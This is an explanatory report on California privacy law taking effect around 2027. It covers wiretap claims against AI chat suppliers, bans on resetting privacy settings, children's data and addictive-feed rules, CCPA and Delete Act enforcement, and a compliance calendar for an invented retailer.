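A company that takes part in a conversation does not wiretap it under section 631, so most disputes concern the outside firm that supplies the software. If that firm is only an extension of the company, as a tape recorder would be, it has not intercepted anything. If it is a separate listener, it needs the customer's consent.

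Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a supplier that records website visitors' activity is an extension of the website's owner or a separate party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge treated a firm that recorded visitors' activity on a diet company's website as an extension of that company, because no one claimed the firm had used the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the supplier was capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it had not done so.

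*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the second test to AI. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's software listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it only provided a tool. The judge let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models. Under this test, it did not matter whether Google had done so.

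*Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025) involved an AI assistant that took phone orders for a Domino's restaurant. A customer alleged that ConverseNow used callers' conversations to improve its own products, and the judge let her wiretap claim proceed. Her allegation was stronger than the one in the Google case because it concerned actual use. Neither ruling decided whether the supplier had broken the law, because both came before the parties had presented their evidence.

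The capability test has a serious weakness, because almost any cloud firm that processes a conversation is technically able to reuse it, and the test could make firms liable even if they have never done so. But callers can rarely find out how a supplier uses their data before they sue, so a test based on actual use would let many suppliers get lawsuits dismissed early. A supplier is safest if both its contract and its systems prevent it from training models on its clients' calls. A promise not to train without the client's permission is weaker, because the client could give permission without asking the caller.

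The company that hires the supplier is also at risk, because section 631 covers anyone who helps another person wiretap. A shop that adds an outside firm's AI chat window to its website could face a claim even if it never reads the chats. The simplest precaution is to tell customers before a conversation begins that an outside firm will record and analyse it, and to get their consent.

### Was SB 690 a good compromise?

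Business groups argued that legislators never meant CIPA to govern ordinary websites, and that the CCPA already does so by letting people opt out. They also said the lawsuits mainly benefit lawyers. The alliance cited an analysis of 64 class actions over healthcare websites in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each. This comparison is misleading because it sets a total against one person's share. In a case with 200,000 members, payments of $17.67 would add up to about $3.5 million.

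Privacy advocates objected that the CCPA's right to opt out does little against trackers that people do not know about. The CCPA also gives people no right to sue over such tracking. Ortiz reported that opponents of the final bill included the ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center, while Meta, Google, Amazon and X supported it. Opponents argued that the Attorney General's office lacks the resources to replace private lawsuits and that the retroactive rule could end major cases against technology companies.

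The committee's staff thought people would lose little, because they could still sue over secret surveillance under other laws. That is true when a tracker collects search terms or messages, but less convincing for location data, which courts do not usually treat as the contents of a communication. App users like those in the Kochava case could no longer bring a pen-register claim, and a wiretap claim over their location would probably fail. They would have to rely on computer-access law or general privacy claims, which do not provide $5,000 without proof of loss.

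Legislators could have protected small firms without also protecting Meta and Google, for example by limiting SB 690 to businesses below a certain size. They could also have lowered the fixed damages. Requiring proof of harm would have been worse, because the harm from a leak of personal data often appears much later and is hard to trace.

Newsom urged the Legislature to restrict more website-tracking claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. In his signing message, which WilmerHale quotes, he described other parts of CIPA as "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants".

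### AB 2561 and privacy settings

AB 2561, by Assemblymember Valencia, deals with software that changes people's privacy settings without asking. After Apple released the iOS 17 update in 2023, some iPhone users noticed that two settings they had turned off were on again. One of them, "iPhone Analytics", sends Apple data about how people use their devices and apps. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, called this kind of reset "privacy-slamming".

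The law bans operating systems and apps from undoing a user's "affirmative configuration" of a privacy setting without the user's consent. A privacy setting is any option in an app's privacy menu, or a similarly labelled menu, that lets the user control how the app collects, uses, shares, keeps or otherwise processes their personal information. This includes options that no law requires, such as a switch for personalised recommendations.

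Consent has the same meaning as in the CCPA, so it must be specific and informed, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. According to Sourcepoint, a company may change a setting without consent if state or federal law, a court order or a subpoena requires it. It may also end a service or remove a privacy option, as long as the change maintains or increases the user's existing protection.

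The original bill went further, requiring every operating system and app to start with its most protective settings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026). TechNet (2026), writing for a coalition of trade groups, objected that such defaults could stop some features from working and delay emergency services that need a phone's location. In April, Valencia agreed to drop the requirement. The final bill passed the Assembly 79–0 and the Senate 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026).

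The objection about emergencies was a reason to add an exception to the protective defaults, not to drop them. Without those defaults, AB 2561 helps only people who have changed their settings, because a company can still release an app with every kind of data collection switched on.

It is also unclear how far the law applies to a phone's own settings. It covers operating systems, but its definition of a privacy setting refers to an option in an application's menu. Apple could argue that "iPhone Analytics" falls outside that definition because it belongs to the operating system, not an app. A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would leave the rule on operating systems with little effect.

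### An example: an update turns on an AI feature

Suppose Nadia uses a messaging app. Its privacy menu has a switch labelled "Allow automated tools to read my messages", and she has turned it off. In February 2027, an update adds an AI assistant that reads messages to summarise them.

| What the update does | Under AB 2561 |
|---|---|
| Turns her switch back on | Banned without her consent |
| Asks her clearly whether the assistant may read her messages, and she agrees | Allowed |
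| Turns the switch on after she accepts new terms of use that mention AI | Banned, because accepting general terms is not consent |
| Removes the switch and lets the assistant read everyone's messages | Banned, because it reduces her protection |
| Leaves her switch off but adds a new one for the assistant, already turned on | Probably banned, but the company has an argument |

In the last case, the company could argue that it has not undone any of Nadia's choices, because she never configured the new switch. But she had refused to let any automated tool read her messages, and the assistant is one. Her case would be much weaker if the original switch had covered only advertising.

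If Nadia had never touched the original switch and it was on by default, AB 2561 would not stop the assistant from reading her messages. The Consumer Federation of California, a supporter of the bill, complained that technology companies were adding AI tools to email, search and social media and opting people in automatically. AB 2561 prevents this only when the tool overrides a choice the user has already made.

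The law also does not stop the app from asking Nadia again every day until she agrees. When someone opts out of the sale or sharing of their data, the CCPA makes the business wait at least 12 months before asking them to allow it again, but that rule does not cover a switch for an AI assistant.

AB 2561 does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. Because it is outside the CCPA, CalPrivacy cannot enforce it, but it also applies to developers too small for the CCPA to cover. The Attorney General and other public prosecutors could probably seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Nadia could sue under that law only if she had lost money or property, and she may not have lost either when an app read her messages without permission.

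## What changes for children's data and personalised feeds?

Two laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, give young people extra protection. AB 2246 requires many online businesses to give children under 18 private default settings, and limits what those businesses can do with children's data. AB 1709 stops social media platforms and similar services from giving users under 16 feeds that an algorithm selects based on their past behaviour.

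### Why California replaced its 2022 law

AB 2246 repeals the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the Legislature modelled on a British code and passed unanimously in 2022. The Act covered businesses whose online services children were likely to use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), a business had to assess in writing how a new service might harm children, for instance by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks. Businesses also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

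Other rules limited profiling, unnecessary data collection and "dark patterns" (interface designs that undermine people's choices). A business could not use a child's data in a way it had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A federal district judge blocked the whole Act in 2023, and did so again after an appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, narrowed the order both times but left two groups of rules blocked:

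- **The written assessments.** In 2024 the court held that these probably violated the First Amendment, because they made businesses give opinions about harmful content.
- **Most of the limits on data use, and the rule on dark patterns.** In March 2026 the court held that these were probably too vague.

In the second appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) wrote for the court that a business could not tell whether "materially detrimental" included sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. The Act also allowed some uses of data that were in "the best interests of children". California argued that family courts apply the same standard every day. But a family judge decides what is best for one child after hearing the facts, while a business would have had to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

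The court did not hold that limits on children's data violate free speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out that legislators could therefore remove the vague terms and keep the substance. AB 2246 largely does this, and it also keeps the old definition of a covered service and the duty to estimate ages. The court had lifted the block on both because NetChoice had not shown how they would affect the full range of businesses, so a challenger with better evidence could seek to block them again.

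### What businesses may do with children's data

AB 2246 uses the CCPA's definitions, so it applies only to businesses large enough for the CCPA to cover. Under the final text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, the service must also be one that children can reasonably be expected to use. Signs of this include advertisements marketed to children, evidence that many children routinely use the service, and features such as cartoons or games. A general video site can therefore qualify even if most of its users are adults.

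Children's default settings must offer "a high level of privacy". A business may collect a child's precise location by default only when the service strictly needs it, and must show the child an obvious sign while it does so. The table compares the other main data rules with those the court blocked.

| Practice | When the 2022 Act allowed it | When AB 2246 allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling a child by default | With safeguards, if the service needed it or it was in children's best interests | With safeguards, if the service needs it or it is necessary to enhance a child's safety, privacy or education |
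| Collecting, selling, sharing or keeping data that the service does not need | If it was in children's best interests | For a few legal purposes, such as obeying a court order |
| Using a child's data for a new purpose | If it was in children's best interests | For safety, security, measurement, auditing, system improvement or compliance with the law |

The second rule could have the largest effect. The CCPA requires permission to sell or share the data of people under 16, but lets a business sell a 17-year-old's data until she objects. Selling data is rarely necessary to provide a service, and AB 2246 has no exception for consent. For the services it covers, it therefore comes close to a ban on selling children's data of any kind. (SB 1119 separately limits targeted advertising to children who use companion chatbots, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes.)

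Profiling includes any automated use of personal information to predict someone's interests or behaviour, so it covers most recommendation systems. But AB 2246 restricts profiling only when a business turns it on by default, so a 17-year-old could still turn on personalised recommendations herself.

The April draft banned default profiling without exceptions. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the ban could expose teenagers to more harmful content, because platforms use personalisation to filter it out. They added that personalisation helps teenagers find school friends and sports teams. The final law allows profiling for safety, which addresses the first objection. A company that wants to suggest friends by default would have to show that its service needs the profiling.

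The final wording may create a new problem because it requires "appropriate safeguards" without defining them. One of the blocked rules used the same phrase, although the court mainly criticised other terms.

A company that runs a video app could argue that the exception for "system improvement" lets it train a recommendation model on children's viewing records. But the exception applies only to the rule on new purposes, so the company would still have to show that it needs to keep those records to provide the service the child is using. That would be difficult if it wanted to train an unrelated AI product.

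### "Reasonable steps" and contract terms

AB 2246 also requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent four risks to children:

1. physical harm or financial loss that the business could reasonably foresee;
2. psychological or emotional harm that is both severe and foreseeable, judged by its effect on "a reasonable child";
3. a highly offensive violation of a child's legal right to privacy;
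4. unlawful discrimination.

The law does not list the steps, so what counts as reasonable will depend on the service and the risk. For instance, if an app shows children's locations to strangers, turning that feature off would be an obvious step. The law does not require a business to monitor or remove other people's posts, or to rank content in any particular way.

This wording is clearer than the 2022 Act's. The court had worried that a business could be liable if any one of millions of children reacted badly to a design, and the "reasonable child" standard makes such liability less likely. Companies can still argue about how bad psychological harm must be before it is "severe".

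A child can also void a contract term if the child or a parent agreed to the contract "as a result of a design feature" of the service. Suppose a 13-year-old joins a drawing app because a pop-up promises free stickers, and the terms of service let the company train AI on her pictures. She could void that term, and the company could no longer rely on it as permission. To remove pictures the company had already collected, she would need to use the CCPA's right to delete.

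AB 2246 does not define "design feature" or require the feature to be deceptive. Read literally, the rule could apply to almost any contract that a child accepts because an app looks appealing. A court may well look for a narrower meaning.

The Attorney General and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the 2022 Act. Children and parents cannot sue under AB 2246.

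### How AB 1709 defines an addictive feed

AB 1709, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, bans platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) names two such features, addictive feeds and autoplay, and lets the Attorney General add others. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) also lists infinite scroll, but the final text mentions it only in the Legislature's findings.

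With several exceptions, AB 1709 defines a feed as addictive if it shows multiple pieces of media that users made or shared, and the service chooses or ranks them using information about the user or the user's device.

Suppose Theo, who is 14, often watches skateboarding videos on an app. The app records how long he watches each one, uses a model to predict which others will hold his attention, and shows him those first. This is an addictive feed because it ranks videos using information about what he watched before. The table shows how the definition would apply to other designs.

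| What the app shows Theo | Addictive feed? |
|---|---|
| New posts from accounts he follows, latest first, with no video starting by itself | No |
| Posts from accounts he follows, ranked by how likely he is to watch them | Yes |
| Results for "skateboard tricks", if the app does not link the search to him afterwards | No |
| Videos chosen today because of what he searched for last week | Yes |
| The same list of popular videos that every user sees | No |
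| The next video in a creator's existing series, if he has to press play | No |

The definition describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative" and "intended to maximize engagement". The better reading is that these phrases describe the features listed after them and aren't something prosecutors must prove, since the separate definition of an addictive feed has no such requirement. A platform could still argue that prosecutors must prove both about its own feed.

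A feed that contains only videos made by the platform's own AI might not meet the definition, because no user made or shared them. The Attorney General could close that gap with a regulation.

AB 1709 covers websites and apps that offer an addictive feature as a significant part of their service. It exempts those where users interact only through purchases or reviews, and those whose feeds are mainly for cloud storage. A covered platform may let someone under 16 keep an account without addictive features. Otherwise, it must delete the account and its associated personal information. The maximum penalty is $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one.

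An older law, SB 976 from 2024, already restricts addictive feeds for everyone under 18 but lets parents consent to them. The combined rules for a personalised feed on a covered platform are:

| User's age | Rule from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Under 16 | Banned, even if a parent agrees |
| 16 or 17 | Needs a parent's consent under SB 976, and must usually be off by default under AB 2246 |
| 18 or over | Allowed once the platform has checked the user's age |

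### Does checking ages require more data?

AB 1709 creates a privacy problem of its own, because to keep personalised feeds from 15-year-olds, a platform must check the age of every user who gets such a feed, including adults. The Citrus Heights Sentinel (2026) reported the objection that stricter age checks would create "honeypots of sensitive data" and expose users of all ages to breaches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly warned in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) of a threat to the privacy and free speech of all Californians.

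The law tries to limit this risk by relying first on a signal from the user's device. From January 2027, the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law, requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. The platform then gets the bracket without asking for a passport. AB 2246 uses the same system.

A platform may receive no signal when someone opens its website in a browser, because the system centres on apps that people download. The platform must then use the age check required by SB 976. Some platforms might ask for an identity document or a face scan. Others might estimate age from the behaviour they already record, which requires no new data but is a form of profiling.

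The Ninth Circuit considered a similar objection to the 2022 Act. The district judge had assumed that estimating ages would require collecting private information, but Smith noted that California had offered evidence of methods that need no additional data. This evidence shows that platforms can protect privacy while checking ages, but it doesn't show that all of them will choose to do so.

AB 2246 bans businesses from keeping age-check data longer than they need it to estimate age. An earlier draft also banned them from using the data for any other purpose. The final text bans only keeping it for another purpose, so a company might argue that it can use an adult's data for something else immediately and then delete it. The separate rule on new purposes would prevent most such uses of a child's data.

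AB 1709 requires the check only before a platform provides an addictive feature, so people can also avoid it by using a plain feed if the platform offers one. Where the device signal works or a plain feed is available, the privacy risk is smaller than the objectors suggest. The risk is most serious on platforms that offer only personalised feeds and ask for documents when there is no signal.

EFF also argued that the amended bill still banned under-16s from social media. EPIC (2026) disagreed, saying that AB 1709 had begun as a complete ban but now preserved young people's access. The final text supports EPIC, since it expressly allows accounts without addictive features. But the bill could still amount to a ban in practice if platforms decide that a separate version for teenagers is not worth building.

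Assemblymember Lowenthal's office defended the bill by arguing that social media companies risk children's health for profit. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, responded to the free speech objection in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026), saying the bill "goes after the design, not the speech". Neither argument resolves the concern about age data.

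A new e-Safety Advisory Commission will study that concern, among others. Its seven members, four of them chosen by the governor, can advise on the accuracy and privacy of age checks and on the Attorney General's regulations. They must report to the Legislature and governor every year. Assemblymember Lowenthal's office described a commission that would also enforce the law, but the final version can only advise.

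### The lawsuits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate federal lawsuits against Attorney General Rob Bonta on November 4, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). The companies want the courts to block the law before it takes effect in January. No court had ruled when Lecher reported on the cases two days later.

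Meta, Google and TikTok all rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta argues that AB 1709 would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Google emphasises parents' right to choose, and TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

The same companies lost a similar dispute over SB 976. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld that law's limits on personalised feeds in September 2025, and the companies then sued individually (Daily Journal, 2025). In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the platform's speech.

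EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* argues that the new suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected. The comparison is strong for feeds, because AB 1709 took its definition of them almost unchanged from SB 976. Meta's argument about editing is also weak in practice, because the law restricts ranking based on information about the user. Meta could still remove posts or promote some over others if it applied the same standards to everyone.

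Google's argument about parents is newer. SB 976 lets a parent agree to a personalised feed, but AB 1709 does not, so a judge could uphold the first law and still find the second goes too far. Davila's decision does not bind other trial judges, and TikTok filed its new case in a different federal district from Google and Meta, so the courts could disagree about whether California can enforce the law in January.

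## How are the laws enforced, and what must a business do?

CalPrivacy and the Attorney General both enforce the CCPA, and CalPrivacy is the main enforcer of the Delete Act. Consumers can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. The fine for one violation is modest, but it can apply to each person affected, so the total can be large. For most companies, the largest group of new duties starts on January 1, 2027.

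### How a case proceeds

CalPrivacy's Enforcement Division investigates consumer complaints and can also open cases itself. It then settles with the company or takes the case to an administrative hearing, and the agency's board decides the outcome. The Attorney General sues companies in court, sometimes with local district attorneys. A company cannot be required to pay both an administrative fine and a civil penalty for the same violation.

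An investigation can go well beyond the original complaint. The Senate Committee on Appropriations noted in its 2026 analysis of SB 923 that CalPrivacy often checks a company against dozens of CCPA provisions, because violations rarely occur alone. A customer's report of a broken web form could therefore lead the agency to review the company's trackers, contracts and privacy notices. The vast majority of cases settle before the agency takes formal action.

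CalPrivacy receives far more complaints than it can investigate. Consumers submitted more than 6,000 in 2025, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Each enforcement attorney had about 58 CCPA cases, and thousands more were waiting. Attorneys also spent about a quarter of their time on the first review of complaints.

According to Chitambira's *Administrative & Budget Update* (2026), the agency had 53 authorised positions until June 2026. Chitambira told the board in August that the agency's budget for the year from July 2026 is $19.7 million, up from $16.6 million, and pays for nine more positions. The governor's budget request had included six enforcement posts, five of them for attorneys.

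CalPrivacy keeps the money from its CCPA fines for its own work under that law, which could give it a reason to seek large fines. But the fund that holds this money supplies only 7% of the agency's budget. Most of the rest comes from general state revenue and the data brokers' registry fund.

### How much a violation can cost

Orrick and FMG's *Key Updates to CCPA Fines and Penalties for 2025* give the current CCPA amounts. The Delete Act sets its own daily fines.

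| Violation | Amount | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| CCPA violation | Up to $2,663 | CalPrivacy or the Attorney General |
| CCPA violation that is intentional or involves a child under 16 | Up to $7,988 | CalPrivacy or the Attorney General |
| Broker fails to register, or registers false information | $200 a day | CalPrivacy |
| Broker fails to delete data after a DROP request | $200 per request per day | CalPrivacy |
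| Data breach covered by the CCPA | $107 to $799 per consumer per incident, or actual losses if higher | Consumers |

CalPrivacy must post the next inflation-adjusted CCPA amounts by January 15, 2027, under the statute that CounselStack reproduces.

A broker that deletes data on 5,000 DROP users 20 days late would owe a fine of $20 million (5,000 requests × 20 days × $200). For registering 20 days late, it would owe only $4,000. More than 300,000 Californians were waiting for deletions when brokers had to start processing requests in August, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). A broker that held data on all of them and ignored every request would have owed $60 million for each day of delay.

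CCPA fines can grow in a similar way if each affected consumer counts as a separate violation, but companies have settled for much less than this method could produce. FedEx's recent $2.975 million fine equals the maximum for about 1,117 ordinary violations, and its websites must have had far more Californian visitors than that.

Under the CCPA, customers can sue a business when someone steals or gains access to certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a social security number, because the business did not take reasonable security measures. If hackers stole such data about 50,000 customers, the company could owe them between $5.35 million and about $40 million, which gives a business another reason to delete data it no longer needs. Customers cannot sue under the CCPA over an ignored deletion request or opt-out.

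### What companies have paid for

From 2022 to May 2026, CalPrivacy and the Attorney General brought roughly a dozen CCPA actions in total, according to CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Update* (2026). By May, CalPrivacy had also brought roughly a dozen actions under the Delete Act. By November, it counted 17 actions against data brokers.

Three recent settlements show what each regulator looks for. The details come from CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) and, for SalesIntel, Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

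| Company and regulator | Alleged conduct | Sum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx (CalPrivacy, November 2026) | Denied selling or sharing data while taking part in targeted advertising, and ignored opt-out signals | $2.975 million | List its trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter |
| Lyft (Attorney General, October 2026) | Offered no way to opt out of data sales inside its app | $1.8 million | Add an in-app opt-out and tell Californians about their right |
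| SalesIntel (CalPrivacy, August 2026) | Registered late as a data broker | $36,400 | Honour DROP requests |

FedEx had an opt-out form and cookie controls, but the form did not apply to online trackers, and the controls meant to handle them did not work properly. A company can therefore break the law even if its website appears to offer every required choice.

SalesIntel's fine equals 182 days at $200 a day. Its case concerned registration, not a failure to delete anyone's data. The case did not test large fines for ignored DROP requests, because brokers had begun processing those requests less than a month before the board's decision.

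An order to change a business practice can cost more than the fine. CalPrivacy fined the clothing retailer Filson $217,987 in November, after the company showed that it could not pay a multi-million-dollar sum. The board also gave Filson 30 days to stop selling data from people's devices to advertising technology companies or sharing it with them. Filson can resume only when it certifies that it has met detailed requirements, including audits and staff training, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Losing targeted advertising could hurt sales for months at a retailer that uses it to find customers.

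Most of these cases began with a complaint or an investigation, but CalPrivacy is also building an Audits Division that can examine companies directly. The agency has proposed rules for the outside audits of data brokers that start in 2028 (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*). It will hold a hearing on its data-broker rules on January 6, 2027.

### An example: an online retailer's calendar

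Fernwick is an invented company that sells camping equipment to adults through a website and an app. It has 400 staff in California and annual revenue of $90 million, so the CCPA covers it. Fernwick buys profiles to add to its customer records and shares browsing data with advertising networks. An outside firm runs its AI chat tool. Since 2024 it has also used software that rates warehouse workers, assigns their shifts and recommends whom to dismiss.

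| Date | Law | What Fernwick must do |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 923 | Delete bought profiles on request, and offer a web form as well as an email address |
| January 1, 2027 | CalPrivacy's ADMT regulations | Give workers the required notice, explanations, and opt-out or appeal |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 1883 | Use no AI tool that reads employees' emotions or collects their neural data |
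| January 1, 2027 | AB 1331 | Keep surveillance tools out of employee bathrooms |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 2561 | Get consent before undoing a privacy setting that an app user chose |
| January 1, 2027 | Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) | Request the age bracket of people who download the app |
| January 31, 2027 | Delete Act | Register as a broker if it sold data in 2026 about people with whom it had no direct relationship |
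| July 1, 2027 | SB 947 | Have a person check any discipline or dismissal based primarily on the software, and notify the employee |
| December 31, 2027 | CCPA regulations | Finish risk assessments for covered activities that began before 2026 |
| April 1, 2028 | CCPA regulations | Send CalPrivacy its first risk-assessment information |
| April 1, 2028 to April 1, 2030 | CCPA regulations | Certify a cybersecurity audit, if it needs one, on a date that depends on its revenue |

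CalPrivacy's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the ADMT date, and its *Audits Update* (2026) gives the filing dates for 2028 onwards. Mondaq explains that selling or sharing personal information requires a risk assessment, so Fernwick needs one for its advertising.

Buying profiles does not make Fernwick a data broker, but reselling them could. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns brokers that an honest mistake in their registration still leads to the daily fine.

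The calendar omits SB 690, which takes effect on January 1, because it protects Fernwick from some lawsuits and imposes no new duty. It also omits AB 1609, a bill on customer-service chatbots, because it is unclear whether the bill will affect Fernwick. According to Venable, writing before the governor acted, the bill would stop large private businesses from presenting these chatbots as human and require them to let customers reach a human agent during business hours. Fernwick should check the bill's final status and whether it counts as a large business.

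### Browser signals under AB 566

AB 566, the California Opt Me Out Act, also starts on January 1, 2027. It requires companies that develop or maintain browsers to include a setting that sends the opt-out signal. Until now, many people have needed a special browser or an extension to send this signal.

The law puts no new duty on Fernwick, which already has to honour such signals under the CCPA. But Fernwick will probably receive many more of them, so a fault in handling them that once affected a few customers could affect thousands.

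CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) sets out what a business must do when it receives a signal. Suppose a customer visits Fernwick's website with the setting turned on:

- **She is not logged in.** Fernwick must stop selling and sharing data linked to that browser or device, including any profile that does not contain her name.
- **She is logged in.** Fernwick knows who she is, so it must also apply the opt-out to her as a customer.
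- **She once gave Fernwick permission to sell her data.** The signal still counts as an opt-out, though Fernwick may tell her about the conflict.

Fernwick cannot make her fill in a form before it honours the signal. CalPrivacy is considering changes to its signal rules and will hold a hearing on January 20, 2027, according to its events page.

### Which systems should the retailer change first?

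Fernwick should start with the trackers on its website and app. It must already honour opt-outs, regulators have been punishing businesses that don't, and AB 566 will soon increase the number of opt-out signals. Fernwick should list every tracker, turn on the opt-out signal in several browsers, and check whether data still reaches the advertising networks. The app needs a separate test and opt-out. Fernwick cannot rely on a supplier's assurance that everything works. In the Hertz case, CalPrivacy's acting head of enforcement, Lara Kehoe Hoffman, said that companies cannot "shift responsibility to others".

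The chat tool needs attention at the same time because customers can still bring wiretapping claims, even though no new deadline applies to it. Fernwick can quickly add a consent request and bar the supplier from training AI on the chats.

The customer database will take longer and has to be ready by January. Fernwick should search all its systems for purchased data now and run a trial deletion request.

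Automatic updates are a particular risk. SalesIntel, for example, sold a service that added personal information to clients' sales and marketing databases, according to CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026). If Fernwick uses a similar service, it needs to check its suppression list before each update.

Fernwick should collect only the information it needs through its new web form. In August, CalPrivacy settled with an Iowa data broker that had allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, Law360 reported in *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. Fernwick may verify a deletion request, but it does not need a passport scan to delete an income estimate.

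The worker software has two deadlines, in January for the ADMT regulations and in July for SB 947. Fernwick can prepare for both by training supervisors to review the software's recommendations properly, but its automated shift assignments will still need a notice in January. Fernwick should also turn off any feature that scores employees' moods, because AB 1883 gives it no extra time.

### What will compliance cost?

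The Legislature's fiscal analyses estimate costs to the state, which depend mainly on how many more people agencies expect to hire. They do not estimate what a company like Fernwick will spend.

CalPrivacy expected SB 923 to add only minor costs in the near term, partly because it did not expect to investigate many more companies at first. It reasoned that a broader deletion right might raise more questions in each investigation, but would not noticeably increase its short-term workload because it already had more potential cases than it could handle. The state Department of Justice expected extra work but gave no figure.

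The Assembly Committee on Appropriations gave a more detailed estimate for AB 1542, the vetoed ban on selling sensitive data. It estimated that CalPrivacy would have needed one attorney and one technology specialist, at a cost of $536,000 in the first year and $520,000 a year after that. That is $268,000 per post in the first year, close to the average for the six enforcement posts in the governor's budget request. The Department of Justice could have spent at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if it had chosen to enforce the ban.

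Business groups argued that AB 1542 would especially harm small and medium-sized companies that rely on targeted advertising, but the committee's summary of their case contains no estimate of the loss. The cost of complying with the laws that passed will vary widely. A retailer with one customer database can search it quickly, while one that has copied purchased data into ten systems may need new software and months of work. Fernwick can reduce its costs and legal risk by buying fewer profiles.

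### Could federal law override California's rules?

Congress could replace California's privacy laws with a weaker national law, and some members have tried. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* reported that new federal bills could override the CCPA and the Delete Act. CalPrivacy formally opposed one of them, the Secure Data Act, and related bills. These bills would have displaced California's opt-out mechanisms, its limits on unnecessary data collection and its power to enforce them, according to Alston & Bird's *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy*.

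Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. CalPrivacy was still issuing fines under the CCPA in mid-November.

The Trump administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, as WilmerHale noted, leading AI executives met President Trump to endorse an approach based on self-regulation. Neither an executive order nor a voluntary agreement with those companies overrides state law by itself, so the government would have to win a case or persuade Congress to act.

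A national privacy law would most directly threaten the CCPA and the Delete Act, along with SB 923 and AB 883. SB 947 and AB 1883 could survive it because they are employment laws, but they would be more exposed to a federal ban on state AI rules. The effect of either federal measure would depend on its exact wording. These risks don't give Fernwick a reason to delay its preparations for January, because California's laws apply unless Congress or a court displaces them.
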